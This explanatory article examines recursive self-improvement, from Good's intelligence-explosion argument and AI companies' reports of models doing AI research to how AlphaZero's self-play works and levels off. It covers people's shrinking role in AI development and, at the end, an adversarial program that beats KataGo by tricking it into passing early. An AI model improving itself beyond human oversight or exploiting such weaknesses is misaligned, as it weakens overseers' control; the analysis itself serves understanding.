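# Can AI that designs better AI speed up its own improvement? What AlphaZero and self-play do and do not show

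## What is recursive self-improvement, and why does AlphaZero come up?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which improvements to an AI system make it, or its successor, better at producing further improvements. The idea goes back to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person would design even smarter machines. The term came later, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising it in the 2000s. AlphaZero, a program the AI laboratory DeepMind built in 2017, comes up because it went from random moves to superhuman play in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Some people cite it as a small working example of AI that improves AI, while others think it shows little about that.

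Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it for everything from AI development in which people still do almost all the work to development in which AI does all of it, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says in *When AI builds itself* that "We are not there yet".

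Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun therefore depends on the definition. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that a kind of it has gone on for years, since people use one generation of models to help write the code for the next. That meets the broad definition but falls well short of Anthropic's. The loosest definition covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, as steel tools do when people use them to make better ones. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this would fit almost any technology in history.

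### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person. If people designed the first one, it should be able to design a better machine than they did, which means a machine better than itself. The new machine would be a better designer again, and the process would repeat. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

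Even so, he wrote in his summary of the paper that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he declined to guess at. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this condition along with the rest of the passage in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

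Given Good's definition, the early steps of his argument are hard to fault, but "each machine designs a better one" does not imply an "explosion". Suppose the first machine scores 100 on an ability scale, and successive redesigns add 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, halving each time. Every machine is better than the one before it and the process never stops, but no machine ever reaches 120. Good's premises allow this outcome because they establish that there will be a next improvement, but not how large it will be. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms. An explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find as research advances, or if some input that the machines cannot supply themselves limits progress.

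Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Current AI systems do part of the work of AI research alongside people, and his argument does not establish how much this partial help would speed up progress. The speedup could be large or almost zero, depending on which work is left to people and how long it takes.

### Improving, improving at improving, and accelerating

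Discussions of self-improvement often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest is that a system improves. A spam filter that learns from its users' corrections can keep improving for years without any change in how well or how quickly it learns. A long series of gains is no evidence of anything stronger. Wen (2026) writes in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, that "repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement".

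A stronger claim is that a system improves its ability to improve. One could test this by giving an earlier and a later version of the system the same improvement task, with the same time and computing power, and seeing whether the later version makes more progress. Wen's survey found studies in which systems got better at producing their next updates, though only in limited settings. It found nothing that established "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement".

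Most of the alarm rests on an even stronger claim, that AI systems alone could keep speeding up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute (the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model). Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. The condition on outside inputs matters because those inputs have grown very fast. According to estimates they collected, the leading AI companies doubled or tripled their staff each year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If progress speeds up while inputs are growing this fast, the cause may simply be the extra people and chips.

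A system can get better at making improvements and still not accelerate in this sense. Suppose the technology stands at 100 and AI adds 10 points a year, a growth rate of 10%. Some years later the technology stands at 200 and the AI, now more capable, adds 15 points a year with the same staff and chips. Growth has slowed to 7.5%, because 15 points is a smaller share of 200 than 10 points was of 100. The AI would have to add 20 points a year to keep growth at 10%, and more than 20 for self-sustaining acceleration. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the returns have fallen well below that level, and steady growth has required ever more research effort. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback in AI is not yet strong enough either, though it appears to be strengthening.

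For the same reason, a company could achieve recursive self-improvement by Anthropic's definition and never see an explosion. AI could take over every task in AI research, and progress could still slow down if good ideas became scarce faster than the AI got better at finding them.

Most people use "intelligence explosion" to mean very rapid growth in AI capability produced by recursive self-improvement, also called "fast takeoff" or "foom". Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for a mathematical extreme in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats such infinities as a property of the equations and expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects one to happen, because some limit would apply first. People still disagree about how far and how fast capabilities would rise before that point.

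### The training loop and the research loop

Much of the disagreement about AlphaZero is about what exactly improves. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of on rules that a programmer wrote. Training adjusts these parameters until the network does its task well. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions and receives rewards or penalties, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to make rewarded actions more likely.

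A network can learn to play noughts and crosses well by playing many thousands of games. After each game, it receives a point if it won, and a learning algorithm adjusts its parameters. This is a training loop, in which a fixed learning algorithm repeatedly updates one model. The parameters keep changing, but the learning algorithm, the network's layout and the code that runs it stay the same throughout.

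A research loop changes those fixed parts. Researchers, or AI systems working in their place, alter the learning algorithm, code, data or hardware, test the change, keep it if it helps, and repeat. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the stages at that company: designing a possible improvement, writing evaluations to judge it, building the infrastructure to test it at scale, catching bugs, and working the successful ideas into a main training run. A failure at any stage can hold up the whole loop. Together, algorithmic improvements cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

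In a test that works as a miniature research loop, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 reached an average speedup of about 3 times, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the 52 does not represent a speedup of real training, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Comparing models on the same task is more informative. People also set the goal and the measure of success in advance, so Claude skipped a good part of a researcher's work.

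The training loop sits inside the research loop, because a researcher must train a network with a new learning algorithm to find out how well the algorithm works. Good's argument is about the research loop. Designing the next machine means choosing its algorithms, code, data and hardware, and a network that only has its parameters adjusted makes none of those choices.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

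For most of the history of AI, people drove every step of the research, but that has changed quickly. Claude's share of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase rose from low single digits in early 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. By August 2026, Claude was leading about 26% of the company's model research and development. By "leading", Anthropic means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude did not run fully autonomously in any of the work Anthropic measured, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and Claude models also did the grading.

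OpenAI described a similar position in November. Its agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, completed nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company still called humans "central to AI development". In September it had described that role as setting research priorities, judging which ideas and results to pursue, and deciding whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

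Some leaders of AI companies expect the human role to shrink further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that it would not be long before AI systems could improve themselves without human intervention, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Elon Musk said in March that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in developing the Grok models at his company xAI, which implies that people are still involved. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that an AI designs its successors unaided.

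### Why people cite AlphaZero

People often cite AlphaZero together with its close predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, but AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself millions of times. Within days it could defeat the versions that had beaten the world's best human players. AlphaZero then used one general method to learn three games, given only the rules of each. These results bear on Good's prediction because a system that can learn without human examples need not be limited to human skill. The speed suggests that a machine might pass through the human range of ability too quickly for anyone to react, and the success in three games makes it harder to dismiss the result as a trick that works only for Go. In Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, the journalist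 Deni Ellis Béchard uses AlphaGo Zero to make Good's idea of rapid self-improvement seem less far-fetched.

As AlphaZero's network gets stronger, it plays better games against itself and then learns from those games. Each gain helps produce the next, which is close to the broad definition of recursive self-improvement. But this all happens inside a training loop. DeepMind's researchers wrote the learning algorithm, and AlphaZero never altered it. Good's argument depends on a machine that can design better machines, and AlphaZero, though superhuman at chess, cannot propose a better way to train chess programs.

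AlphaZero may be a small case of Good's loop, or it may be a different process that produces a similar-looking curve. Which it is depends on where the gains in self-play come from and whether further gains get easier or harder as the player gets stronger.

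## How does AlphaZero get stronger by playing itself?

AlphaZero improves because a tree search can usually find a better move than its neural network picks without looking ahead. The search uses the network to explore possible sequences of moves. Training then adjusts the network so that its initial guesses come closer to the search's choices. The next search starts from these better guesses and chooses better moves again.

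DeepMind introduced the method with AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described that system, and *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gave the full account of AlphaZero.

### The network and the search

The network takes a board position as input and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move, a first guess at which moves are good. The other is the value, a prediction of the result for the player whose turn it is, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw. Before training, the network's parameters are random, so both outputs are useless.

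To choose a move during training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows moves that earlier simulations explored and continues until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds it to a tree of possible continuations. The search then goes back through the moves that led there, updating how many simulations have taken each move and the average value of the positions those simulations reached. A position that is good for one player is bad for the other, so the sign of the value flips at each turn.

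At every step down the tree, the search takes the move with the highest total of Q + U:

Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

- s is a position in the tree, and a is a possible move from it.
- Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached after playing a from s. It is 0 if none has tried the move.
- P(s, a) is the probability that the network gives to move a.
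- N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have taken move a from s, and N(s) is the total for all moves from s.
- c is a number that sets how much the search explores.

Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. U is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move. If the network overrates a move, the search will try it often at first and then shift to others as results accumulate.

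This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method from the mid-2000s that did not originally need a neural network. According to the documentation of OpenSpiel, a software library for research on games, the ordinary method judges a position by playing random moves from it and starts by treating all moves as equally likely to be good. AlphaZero instead gets both the judgement and the starting probabilities from its network.

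### One position, worked through

Suppose AlphaZero has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network initially gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Move B gives up a piece but wins back something more valuable a few moves later, which these initial probabilities don't reflect. Simulations that begin with A, B and C reach positions with average values of 0.10, 0.19 and 0.12, respectively.

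After nine simulations, six have begun with A, three with B and none with C. The exploration number c starts at 1.25, according to Straka (2024), in *UCB, Monte Carlo Tree Search, AlphaZero*, a university lecture. The totals are:

- A: 0.10 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 3/7 = 0.42
- B: 0.19 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.47
- C: 0 + 1.25 × 0.1 × 3/1 = 0.38

The tenth simulation therefore begins with B, although the network rated A twice as highly. After 800 simulations, 200 have begun with A, 560 with B and 40 with C. By then c has risen to about 1.29, and the three totals are all about 0.21. Move B has the best average, so its total matches the others with a much smaller bonus, which is why it has received most of the visits.

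Dividing the visits by 800 gives 0.25 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.05 for C. These shares are the revised move probabilities, and the network is trained to match them. AlphaZero also uses them to choose its move. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picks at random in proportion to the shares, so it would play B 70% of the time. After that, it plays the most visited move.

The random choices keep the games from all being alike. For the same reason, AlphaZero mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, giving the noise a weight of 25%. Without it, the search might never try a good move that the network had wrongly given a very low probability, and the mistake could persist indefinitely.

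### What the network learns from a game

AlphaZero plays both sides, running a new search for every move, until the game ends. The rules then determine the result, z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Each position becomes a training example with two targets: the share of the search's visits that each move received, and z from the point of view of the player whose turn it was.

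The learning algorithm measures the network's error with a formula called a loss function:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

Here l is the loss, v is the value the network predicted, and z is the actual result. For each move a, π(a) is the move's share of the search's visits and p(a) is the probability the network gave it. The sign Σ means adding up over all moves, θ stands for the network's parameters, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and k is a small constant.

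The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network predicted 0.10 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81. The second term penalises move probabilities that differ from the visit shares. In the example it is 1.09, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the visit shares of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The last term penalises large parameters, which helps stop the network from memorising its training examples.

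The algorithm then changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Each change is based on 4,096 positions, so no single position has much influence, and the network's probability for B will rise only part of the way towards 0.70. But the network uses the same parameters for every position, so an adjustment that raises the probability of this sacrifice can also raise the probability of similar sacrifices in positions it hasn't been trained on.

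### Why the player keeps improving

Distillation means training a network to produce directly what a slower process worked out. If the search stayed the same, distillation could only bring the network up to the search's level. But AlphaZero's search uses the network, so each improvement in the network raises the level the search can reach. With a better first guess from the network, the search wastes fewer of its 800 simulations on poor moves and can follow good ones further. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe each round as a small improvement that also raises the quality of the next games.

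A search can beat the network that guides it, partly because looking ahead reaches positions that are easier to judge. The network may fail to predict that a sacrifice works, but it may well correctly evaluate the winning position five moves later. Some simulations also reach the end of the game, where the search can use the exact result under the rules instead of the network's estimate.

Averaging the network's evaluations also helps, because the network overrates some positions and underrates others, and these errors tend to cancel out over a large part of the search tree. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with the search in traditional chess programs, which assumes best play by both sides and can carry the largest error back to the current position.

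The AlphaGo Zero experiments show how much the search adds. Silver and colleagues compared players by Elo rating, a relative measure of playing strength on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The finished network rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 when it used the search. Distillation had brought the network alone close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which searched on 176 graphics chips and had beaten the European champion.

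Search and distillation would not be enough without a source of correct information. At the start, the search averages meaningless values, so its choices are little better than random. But the network can learn from the result of each finished game, which the rules determine correctly however badly both sides played. Once the network predicts results a little better than chance, the search can use those predictions to find better moves.

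The search usually improves on the network, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in every position, and a weakness that both share can persist through training. Straka describes the aim of training as a fixed point, where the network's probabilities already match what the search would return. The network would then have nothing new to learn from the visit shares.

### An opponent of the right strength

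A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game, so the results do not show which of the beginner's moves were better than others. Playing only weaker opponents has the opposite problem, because careless moves win too. Between equals, one good or bad decision can change the result, so the result gives more information about the decisions. In a game without draws, the result carries one bit of information when the players are equal, as much as a coin toss, but only about 0.08 bits on average when one side wins 99% of the time.

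In self-play, AlphaZero always faces an equally strong opponent, from its first random games to superhuman play, because the same network plays both sides. As the network improves, so does its opponent. Nobody has to find or build a series of stronger opponents, and no person could fill that role once AlphaZero passed human level.

AlphaGo Zero had a check to keep its opponent from getting worse. The best network so far generated the games, 25,000 at a time, and a new network replaced it only after winning more than 55% of a 400-game match. AlphaZero dropped this check and always used the latest network. Earlier research had warned of players that cycle through the same strategies or forget what they have learned, but Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero's training progressed smoothly. AlphaGo Zero learned from positions drawn from its last 500,000 games, not just the newest ones.

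### The training runs and their results

| Run | Self-play games | Training time | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 91.2% of games won against Elmo |
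| AlphaZero, Go | 140 million | 13 days | 61% of games won against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in 2016. AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in early 2017. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs for chess and shogi.

AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee's level after 36 hours of training, compared with the several months AlphaGo Lee had trained. After 3 hours, it focused greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its play reflected the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive, and by 70 hours it was playing complex, balanced games. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use and later played some previously unknown ones more often.

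Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It chose the same move as professionals in 54% of positions, against 49% for the self-taught network. Despite being worse at predicting professionals' moves, the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting from random moves.

The training times are short partly because so many chips worked in parallel. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) to generate games and 16 newer ones to train the network. A single chip of the older type would have needed about five years to generate the chess games and 178 years to generate the Go games. Other groups also need a lot of computing to reproduce the AlphaGo Zero approach. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* reports that the Go program built with Facebook's ELF software took two weeks to train on 2,000 graphics chips, and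 that self-play takes up most of the computing time in such projects.

AlphaZero also needed far more practice than a person. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for 50 years would play about 180,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played 27 times as many in its three-day run, and AlphaZero played almost 30 times as many Go games as AlphaGo Zero. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, noticed that AlphaZero's Go figures changed from 21 million games in 34 hours in the preliminary paper to 140 million in 13 days in the final one, while the chess and shogi figures stayed the same.

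AlphaZero's first chess result, in 2017, was 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* reports that critics thought the hardware was unequal and the settings had crippled Stockfish. For the final paper, DeepMind played 1,000 games with three hours per side and gave Stockfish the hardware used in the computer chess championship. It also tested AlphaZero against a newer Stockfish and a version with a strong library of opening moves. AlphaZero won all these matches by a wide margin, so the playing conditions do not explain its success.

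AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Its network guided the search away from bad moves so effectively that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

The Go result is weaker than it looks. *AlphaZero*, a summary on DeepMind's website (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), describes AlphaGo Zero as the strongest Go player known, but AlphaZero played the version that had trained for three days, not the stronger one that had trained for 40. The result does show that the method works without one of AlphaGo Zero's shortcuts. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning, so AlphaGo Zero got eight training positions from every one it played. AlphaZero didn't use these extra positions because chess and shogi lack this symmetry.

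### From checkers to MuZero

Self-play is almost as old as AI research. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that played against another version of itself and adjusted how much weight it gave to features of the board that Samuel had chosen by hand. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, replaced most of this hand-design with a neural network in TD-Gammon, which reached master level at backgammon through self-play. The dice helped by forcing the games into varied positions, whereas AlphaZero has to add noise to get that variety.

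Researchers applied self-play to chess long before DeepMind did. A program called Meep started with random weights, trained against itself and then beat human international masters in 13 of 15 games. Like Samuel's program, it depended on features that people had designed. With the same approach in Go, the programs NeuroGo and RLGO reached only a weak amateur level.

The best programs for chess and checkers combined a search with an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The design did not work well in Go. Monte Carlo tree search raised Go programs to strong amateur level after 2006, and they stayed at that level for years.

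AlphaGo made its breakthrough by adding neural networks to that search. Its first version, in 2015, learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play. A successor beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Plaat recalls that experts had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. For the Lee Sedol match, DeepMind had already trained part of the system on AlphaGo's own games several times, an early form of the AlphaGo Zero loop.

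AlphaGo Zero removed the human games and the hand-designed features. It also merged the network that proposed moves with the one that judged positions. AlphaZero then removed most of what was specific to Go, but it still needed the rules, because its search has to work out which position follows from each move. MuZero, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2020, instead learns its own model of what its moves lead to and uses that model to search. It still learns from the results of playing the real game.

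People made all of these changes between versions. When Silver and colleagues tested designs on the same set of games, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added roughly another 600. Each gain is about as large as the gap between the version that beat the European champion and the one that beat Lee Sedol. These gains came from the research loop, and more self-play by the old AlphaGo would not have produced them.

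An automatic optimiser took over one small part of this work, choosing the settings for AlphaGo Zero's search. DeepMind ran the optimiser again before the 40-day run, using the network from the three-day run. People still decided which settings it could change and how to measure success. DeepMind reused most of these search settings in AlphaZero for all three games.

### What changed during training and what people fixed

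AlphaGo Zero needed no human intervention once a training run had started, but people had already decided how it would learn. Matthew Lai, who worked on AlphaZero, posted many of its settings in a chess forum thread, *Alphazero news* (2018), including the exact training steps at which learning would slow down.

During a run, AlphaZero changed:

- **The network's parameters**, over 700,000 training steps.
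- **The training games**, which became stronger and harder as the network improved.

Before the run, people fixed:

- **The learning rule:** how to adjust the parameters, how many positions to use at each step, and how large the adjustments should be at each stage.
- **The architecture:** the number and type of the network's layers, and the way it represents the board and the moves.
- **The search:** the selection rule, the 800 simulations per move, and the amount of random exploration.
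- **The objective:** to match the search's visit shares and predict the result, with the rules of the game deciding who won.
- **The hardware:** the number and type of chips for generating games and for training the network.

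## Does self-play speed up as it goes, or level off?

In the published training runs, self-play levels off on the usual rating scale. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero gained rating points quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Each run used the same chips throughout, so it is a fair test of whether gains in skill can speed up further gains without more outside input. However, the answer depends partly on the scale, because the same progress can look like acceleration on one scale and slowdown on another.

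### What an Elo rating measures

The Elo system comes from human chess tournaments. It turns game results into ratings, which then predict the results of future games:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the ratings of players A and B, and E is A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If A leads by 200 points, E is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. If A leads by 400 points, E is about 0.91. E depends only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, and saying that one player's Elo is twice another's is meaningless.

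*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) describes Elo as the logarithm of playing strength. A player with three times its opponent's playing strength should score three points for every one the opponent scores. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies playing strength by ten.

Suppose a program gains 400 points in its first week of training, 200 in its second and 100 in its third:

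| Week | Elo gain | Playing strength at the end | Gain in playing strength | Expected score against the untrained program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | – | 0.50 |
| 1 | 400 | 10 | 9 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 200 | 31.6 | 21.6 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 100 | 56.2 | 24.6 | 0.98 |

The Elo gains halve every week, while the gains in playing strength keep growing. The expected score barely changes after the first week because it can never exceed 1. None of these is the single correct scale of skill, so a claim that a program is improving "faster and faster" is hard to interpret without knowing which scale is used. A steady Elo gain means steady percentage growth in playing strength, and a flattening Elo curve means this growth rate is falling.

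Some comparisons avoid the problem. A program that has stopped improving has stopped on every scale of skill. One can also compare how much computing two training methods need to reach the same level of play, which does not require a unit of skill.

### The published training curves

In the preliminary AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues plot Elo over 700,000 training steps for each game. They report that AlphaZero passed the shogi program Elmo after 110,000 steps, AlphaGo Lee after 165,000 and the chess program Stockfish after 300,000. Most of each run came after AlphaZero had overtaken its rival. Neumann and Gros describe the late parts of the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero curves as long tails with minimal improvement.

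The chess curve probably exaggerates the slowdown. Strong chess players draw so many games that even a clearly better player scores only a little above half, which compresses the ratings. A gain of 100 Elo points in chess is therefore not comparable to a gain of 100 in Go.

AlphaGo Zero's two runs show that a curve can flatten well below the highest level the method can reach. The 40-day run, with the larger network, finished 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. By the Elo formula, a player with that lead would lose only about one game in 4,100. But according to the lecture slides *AlphaZero Results*, the second network had 40 blocks of layers instead of 20 and also trained for much longer, so the two results do not show how much each change contributed.

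### What sets the level

Smaller games let researchers separate these effects. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style players of Hex, a game in which each side tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. In each run, the player's rating followed a rough S-shape, rising slowly from random play, then steeply, then leveling off.

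Jones then took the best rating any player achieved with each amount of training compute. On the steep part of this curve, ten times as much compute added about 500 Elo points. With a fixed set of chips, ten times the compute means ten times the training time. If a program gained 500 points between day 1 and day 10, the next 500 would take until day 100, even with the best network size for each stage.

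In Hex, a player with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two-thirds of the games. Jones noticed that the same odds arise if each player draws one random number for each unit of compute and the highest number wins. In that toy model, a player's thousandth draw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of beating all its earlier ones, so improvements become rarer as the player gets better. Jones says the resemblance to Hex may be a coincidence.

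Neumann and Gros found a smaller return in Connect Four and Pentago, where ten times the compute added about 220 points. Playing strength grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.55, compared with about 1.3 in Jones's Hex data. On fixed hardware, each hour of training would therefore add more playing strength than the last in Hex and less in Connect Four, though the percentage growth rate would fall in both. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, which may come from the games or from the design of the networks.

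Network size is one limit on how much a self-play run can improve. When Neumann and Gros trained networks until the networks had almost stopped improving, a network with ten times as many parameters ended up about 350 points higher. AlphaZero cannot enlarge its own network during training, so more self-play does not remove this limit.

Perfect play is another limit. The largest Connect Four networks came within 10 Elo points of a program that solves the game exactly, and Jones's best Hex players matched a perfect player on every board size. Nobody knows how far AlphaZero was from perfect play in chess or Go. Neumann and Gros suggest that the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero networks may have been up to 100 times too small for the compute DeepMind used on them. If so, the curves flattened because of the size of the networks, not because the players had nothing left to learn. Neumann and Gros are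 extrapolating a long way from Connect Four, and they acknowledge that the larger games and different networks may follow another pattern.

A bigger network is not always better, either. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that in checkers and in Oware, a board game played with seeds, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Many games of both kinds end in the same few positions, so these appear very often in the training data. The largest networks became better at judging these endings and worse at judging the early positions that matter more. Perfect play does not explain the limit in Oware, because programs trained with other settings reached higher ratings.

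A trained program can also play better by searching more before each move. In 9×9 Hex, Jones found that a program trained with ten times more compute could play at the same level with about 15 times less search compute. Performance changed smoothly with compute in all of these experiments, without the sudden jumps Jones had thought possible when a network discovered some key idea.

### What people gained by redesigning the method

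KataGo, an open-source Go program, learns through self-play much as AlphaZero does, but its developer, David Wu, changed how it learns. Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo overtook Facebook's ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics chips, or about 1.4 chip-years of computing. ELF had used about 74 chip-years, and Wu estimates the saving at about 50-fold. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF when both programs searched the same number of positions per move.

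To find out where the saving came from, Wu removed one change at a time from shorter training runs and measured how much longer KataGo took to reach the same rating:

| Wu's change | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| Also predict the final score and who will own each point on the board | 1.65 times |
| Let the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Add Go-specific inputs and shortcuts for finishing games | 1.55 times |
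| Mix fast searches with full ones | 1.37 times |
| Also predict the opponent's next move | 1.30 times |
| Explore more moves, but leave the failed experiments out of the training targets | 1.25 times |

The ownership predictions help because a game's result gives little information about where a player went wrong. If KataGo loses after misjudging one corner, the mistake could have been anywhere on the board judging by the result alone, but a wrong prediction about who would own that corner identifies it. KataGo also mixed deep and quick searches, because the network needs many finished games to learn to predict results but needs deep searches to learn better moves. It searched deeply on only a quarter of its turns and learned moves from those, and it played quickly on the rest to finish more games.

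Together the six changes account for a roughly ninefold saving. Wu suspects this is too low because several changes were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. Wu also attributes some of the remainder to differences in how the programs were built. Debugging also helped. After major bug fixes, KataGo overtook its earlier one-week run in just over three days with slightly less hardware, according to *Updates and a New Run*, a post from Jane Street, the trading firm that supported the project.

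A program that improved itself in Good's sense would have to make this kind of gain on its own. It would have to notice that game results are a poor guide to mistakes, think of predicting ownership, test the idea and then find another improvement once the easy ones were gone. One such gain is not self-sustaining acceleration, even though a 50-fold saving in compute would add about 850 Elo points at the rate Jones measured in Hex.

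Volunteers have generated more than 106 million self-play games for KataGo since November 2020, according to its training site, and people have kept redesigning the program. In March 2026 a contributor released a strong new network trained mostly on the existing public games, using a better optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters. In August the project switched its self-play to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Its developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier ones.

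According to the site, its ratings may be somewhat inflated because KataGo's networks play only each other. The site also compares networks that search the same number of positions, which favours large, slow ones. Not every improvement will carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that the best split of computing between finishing more games and searching positions more deeply may differ between Go and chess.

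### A weak player that beats KataGo

Elo also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, and it also fails in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained to beat KataGo that succeed but lose to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo.

Each of these programs, called an adversary, trained against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

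The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while the result was still open, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

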